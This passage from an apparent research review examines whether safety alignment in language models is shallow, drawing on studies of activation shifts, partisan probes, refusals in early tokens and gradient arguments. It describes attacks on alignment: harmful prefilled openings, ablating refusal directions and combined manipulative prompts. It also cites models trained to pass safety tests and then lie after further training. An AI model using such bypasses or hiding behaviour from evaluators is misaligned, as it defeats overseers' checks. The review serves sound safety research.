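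Subtracting one fixed vector on every prompt tests whether the shift is constant, not whether the computation behind it is simple. Nakamura gives a more general version. If k directions capture a share 1 − ε of the shift, replacing the trained model's components along those directions with the base model's removes that share. In the prime number example, replacing the component along u removes the new skill from the output, but all the neurons that test for primes still work.

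A model whose old behaviour has been restored may also still differ from the original model. Huang and colleagues trained models in one direction and then back again. The models' alignment scores returned to the starting level, but the models relearned the original behaviour faster.

### Partisan knowledge behind neutral answers

The third premise has mixed support. Raina and colleagues note that DPO did not reorganise the token embeddings, but they had frozen those embeddings before training. Im and Li found that DPO moved the hidden states of fitting and unfitting statements further apart, which is a change in structure. By contrast, Lee and colleagues found that DPO barely changed the toxic value vectors.

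*The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026), a study of political partisanship in Llama 3.1 8B, provides the best support. Meta trained the Instruct version with supervised fine-tuning, rejection sampling (keeping only the best of several sampled answers) and several rounds of DPO. Tam used a probe trained to classify 190,491 tweets by members of Congress as Democratic or Republican, based on the Instruct model's hidden states at layer 18. Given one tweet from each party, the probe correctly identifies which is which 93.5% of the time.

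Tam then gave both versions of the model 84 unfinished sentences, such as "Abortion access in America should be...", and measured each hidden state along the probe's direction. She also used a sparse autoencoder to count which features were active:

| | Base model | Instruct model |
|---|---|---|
| Range of partisan scores | −0.500 to 1.253 | −0.011 to 0.388 |
| Standard deviation of scores | 0.235 | 0.07 |
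| Different features active across all prompts | 706 | 244 |

The base model continued the abortion sentence with "a right, not a privilege", while the Instruct model called it a complex topic and summarised both sides. Tam identified five features for recognisable partisan content, such as attacks on President Biden, that were sometimes active in the base model but never in the Instruct model. When Tam added the directions of two of these features to the hidden states, the base model's text on political prompts became more partisan, but the Instruct model's text stayed balanced. Tam concludes that training disconnected the partisan structure from the output without removing it.

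The probe shows that the Instruct model still represents partisanship. The comparison with the base model is weaker evidence. Tam trained the probe only on the Instruct model and acknowledges that the base model's scores may therefore not measure partisanship at all. Tam also describes no control for the chat template. If only the Instruct model received the template, and its hidden state was taken from the fixed marker at the end of the template, its scores would probably cluster along almost any direction. Repeating the measurement along random directions would test this.

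The steering experiment covered only 12 prompts. The partisan scores had to move by the same amount in both models, because adding αd to a hidden state always changes its dot product with the probe direction by α times the dot product of d with that direction. The disconnection is also incomplete. In an earlier study, Tam steered the same Instruct model along the whole partisan direction and changed its political content, though sometimes towards the wrong party.

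Some of Tam's results also count against the third premise. On a typical prompt, only 28.3% of the active features were the same in both models. Formatting may explain part of the difference, but so small an overlap is hard to reconcile with a structure that training left unchanged.

Even if the partisan structure survived intact, this would not show that the neutrality is superficial. A model has to represent both sides of an argument to summarise them fairly. We should expect that knowledge to survive whether training changed the model's values or only how it responds, just as someone who gives up lying still knows how to lie.

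### Does training only redistribute old behaviour?

Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026), in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, support the same conclusion with an argument about capabilities. They cite work on reasoning in which reinforcement learning changed how often models used their existing abilities but did not create new ones. They infer that safety training likewise makes models more likely to use their existing ability to refuse, but does not remove their ability to produce harmful content.

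At an ideal optimum, fine-tuning only redistributes probability among answers the base model could already give, because the formula behind DPO multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that depends on its reward. But softmax gives every possible answer some probability, even a correct proof that the base model would write once in a trillion attempts, so any change in behaviour counts as redistribution. The claim is informative only if the base model already gave the new answers fairly often, which researchers have to measure separately for each behaviour.

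Shida and colleagues also report that gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, resisted several kinds of manipulative prompt individually but often failed when they were combined. This is evidence that its safety training generalises poorly. It doesn't show that all safety training only redistributes behaviour, and even training that did only that could change a model's values. For example, the invented agent can still carry out plan A after training but no longer chooses it.

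### Three kinds of shallowness

Researchers call alignment "shallow" when it affects only the first few tokens of an answer, when it changes only a few layers, or when it shifts hidden states along only a few directions. These are independent properties, as three invented cases show:

| What training does | Output tokens affected | Layers changed | Directions used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small changes in all 32 layers choose among 200 opening words, according to the subject, and have no effect after the first word | few | many | many |
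| The last layer recognises 1,000 subjects and adds a different vector for each, at every token | many | few | many |
| Every layer adds a little of the same vector at every token | many | many | few |

Each case is shallow in exactly one sense, so no kind of shallowness implies another.

In real models, the number of directions that matter can depend on how many layers an experiment covers. Nakamura removed the leading directions of the activation shift from the middle quarter or so of each chat model's layers. Removing one direction almost eliminated refusals in Gemma-2-9B. The same effect took about ten directions in Qwen-2.5-7B, and Llama-3.1-8B still refused 10% of harmful prompts with 20 removed. When Nakamura removed 20 directions from just over half of Llama's layers, refusals stopped completely.

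### The first few tokens

Most of the evidence that alignment is shallow in tokens, meaning that it mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer, comes from *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024). On the 330 harmful requests in HEx-PHI, Llama-2-7B-Chat began its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. The base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. Forcing its answers to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced this to 2.1%, without any safety training.

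Qi and colleagues then took harmful answers written by another model and measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the base and chat models' predictions for each token. The divergence was much larger over the first few tokens than later. When an answer already began with several harmful tokens, the chat models' rate of harmful continuations rose from near zero to over 50%.

If a model continues a harmful answer once it has started, that is better evidence of a superficial change than low rank is. A model that has learned to avoid causing harm in general should stop partway through, whereas one that has only learned to open with a refusal would carry on.

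The result is also some evidence against a constant shift of the final hidden state, which would change the log-odds between any two tokens by the same amount at the hundredth position as at the first. The divergence could still fall under a constant shift, because the same change in log-odds affects confident predictions less. If there are only two possible tokens, lowering one token's log-odds by 2 takes its probability from 0.5 to 0.12, or from 0.99 to 0.93. The divergence is 0.33 in the first case and 0.08 in the second. To distinguish a shrinking shift from growing confidence, researchers would have to measure the activation shift at each position in the answer.

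### Why training concentrates there

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, starts from an objective that adds λ times the expected harm of an answer to the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the base model. Training minimises this sum. Let h_t be the expected harm of the finished answer given its first t tokens. Position t then contributes

E[ Cov( h_t, ∇ log π_θ(y_t | y_<t) ) ]

to the gradient of the expected harm. The covariance runs over the possible next tokens, and the average over the possible beginnings of the answer, y_<t.

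To prove this, Young writes the harm of an answer as the average harm over all answers plus the change in expected harm at each token. Changes at earlier tokens don't depend on the choice of token t, and changes at later tokens average out to zero, so only the change at token t contributes. If "Sorry" always leads to a harmless answer and "Sure" to a harmful one, the first token determines whether the answer is harmful. The expected harm stays constant after that, so later positions contribute nothing. Young calls the last position that can affect the harm the "harm horizon".

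Young concludes that standard objectives cannot produce deep alignment. However, the model's predictions at a position can change even if that position contributes nothing to the gradient. All positions share the same weights, so an update from the first token can change the prediction at the fiftieth. Young's theorem about the end point of training omits this effect because it solves for each position separately, as if each had its own weights.

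A sharp horizon also requires that no continuation can change the outcome, but a softmax model always gives some probability to breaking off and refusing. As an illustration that is not from the paper, suppose that after opening with "Sure", the base model breaks off in time to prevent all harm in 1% of cases. With λ = 10, the ideal optimum multiplies the odds of breaking off by e^10, or about 22,000. This raises the probability from 1% to 99.6%, so the optimum is deep.

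Training may still never reach this optimum, which reduces the probability of opening with "Sure" to about 1%, because the rarer that opening becomes, the less it contributes to the gradient. Qi and colleagues similarly explained that when a model nearly always opens with a refusal, training almost never penalizes what it would have written after a different opening.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives a different reason, which applies to supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Once a refusal has begun, the base model already predicts its continuation well, so there is little left to learn. The paper proves that if the base model gives the next token a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient of its predicted probabilities is smaller than C√(2ε), where C limits how strongly the weights affect the logits.

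The proof needs ε to be small. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the start of an answer, but Lyu and colleagues count values around 0.5 as high. With ε = 0.5, the limit is C, which adds no restriction beyond the one they assumed. At a probability of 0.5, the gradient of the supervised loss on the correct token's logit is still half as large as it would be at a probability near zero. The mechanism can therefore explain weaker training on later tokens, but not a near absence of training on them.

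### Deeper alignment from other recipes

*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) attributes shallow alignment to next-token training itself, whatever the alignment method. One cause it proposes is that later tokens have longer chains of context behind them, which dilutes their gradients. But several groups have found that changing the training recipe helps, so next-token training does not always produce shallow alignment.

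Qi and colleagues trained models on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals, which increased the divergence from the base model at later tokens. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used a staged form of DPO. Across three models, its average suppression of unsafe tokens at positions 20–100 was 9.0, compared with 3.3 for standard DPO. In *SAVeR²* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety, the divergence stayed high throughout answers to safety prompts and low on general prompts.

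*ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess a conversation before deciding how to reply. The divergence between its trained and untrained models spread across the assessment, peaked near the decision token and then faded. This fits Young's account well, since the decision largely determines whether the reply will be harmful. It also shows that a brief change can depend on a longer assessment.

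A model may also continue a harmful answer even though its hidden states contain the information it would need to stop. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the template tokens that normally open the assistant's turn into the middle of answers and trained probes on the hidden states at those tokens. The further an answer had progressed, the more easily the probes could separate harmful answers from harmless ones.

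### What would count as evidence of values

Testing whether a model has a value or only a habit requires situations where the two predict different behaviour. Examples include harmful openings and planning tasks in which nobody asks for anything objectionable but the quickest plan would injure a bystander. In the planning task, a model that gives weight to harm should choose another plan, while a model that has only learned to refuse certain requests has no request to refuse. The model should also make the same choice when the task is reworded, translated or changed in irrelevant details. Raina and colleagues list stability across paraphrases and counterfactuals as a goal for future methods, but they did not test for it.

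Factual beliefs need a different test. If training has instilled the belief that a drug is dangerous, that belief should affect the model's inferences as well as its warnings. For example, the model should predict more hospital admissions in a town where many people take the drug.

Experiments on hidden states could help if they tested how the model uses a representation instead of counting directions. In the invented agent, raising the estimated harm of plan B from 0 to 3 lowers that plan's score to 0, and the agent switches to plan A, which scores 1. Researchers could look for a similar estimate in a language model, change it, and check whether the model's plans, advice and refusals all change with it. If only the refusals changed, the estimate would look more like a trigger for a phrase than part of a value.

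Passing such tests once may not be enough. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained models to pass standard safety and honesty tests but to answer harmful requests and lie after one more training step on harmless data. Researchers would therefore need to repeat the tests after a little more training, and also run them on a control model trained only to memorise refusals. If the control passes a test, that test can't show whether a model has learned a value or only a habit of refusing.
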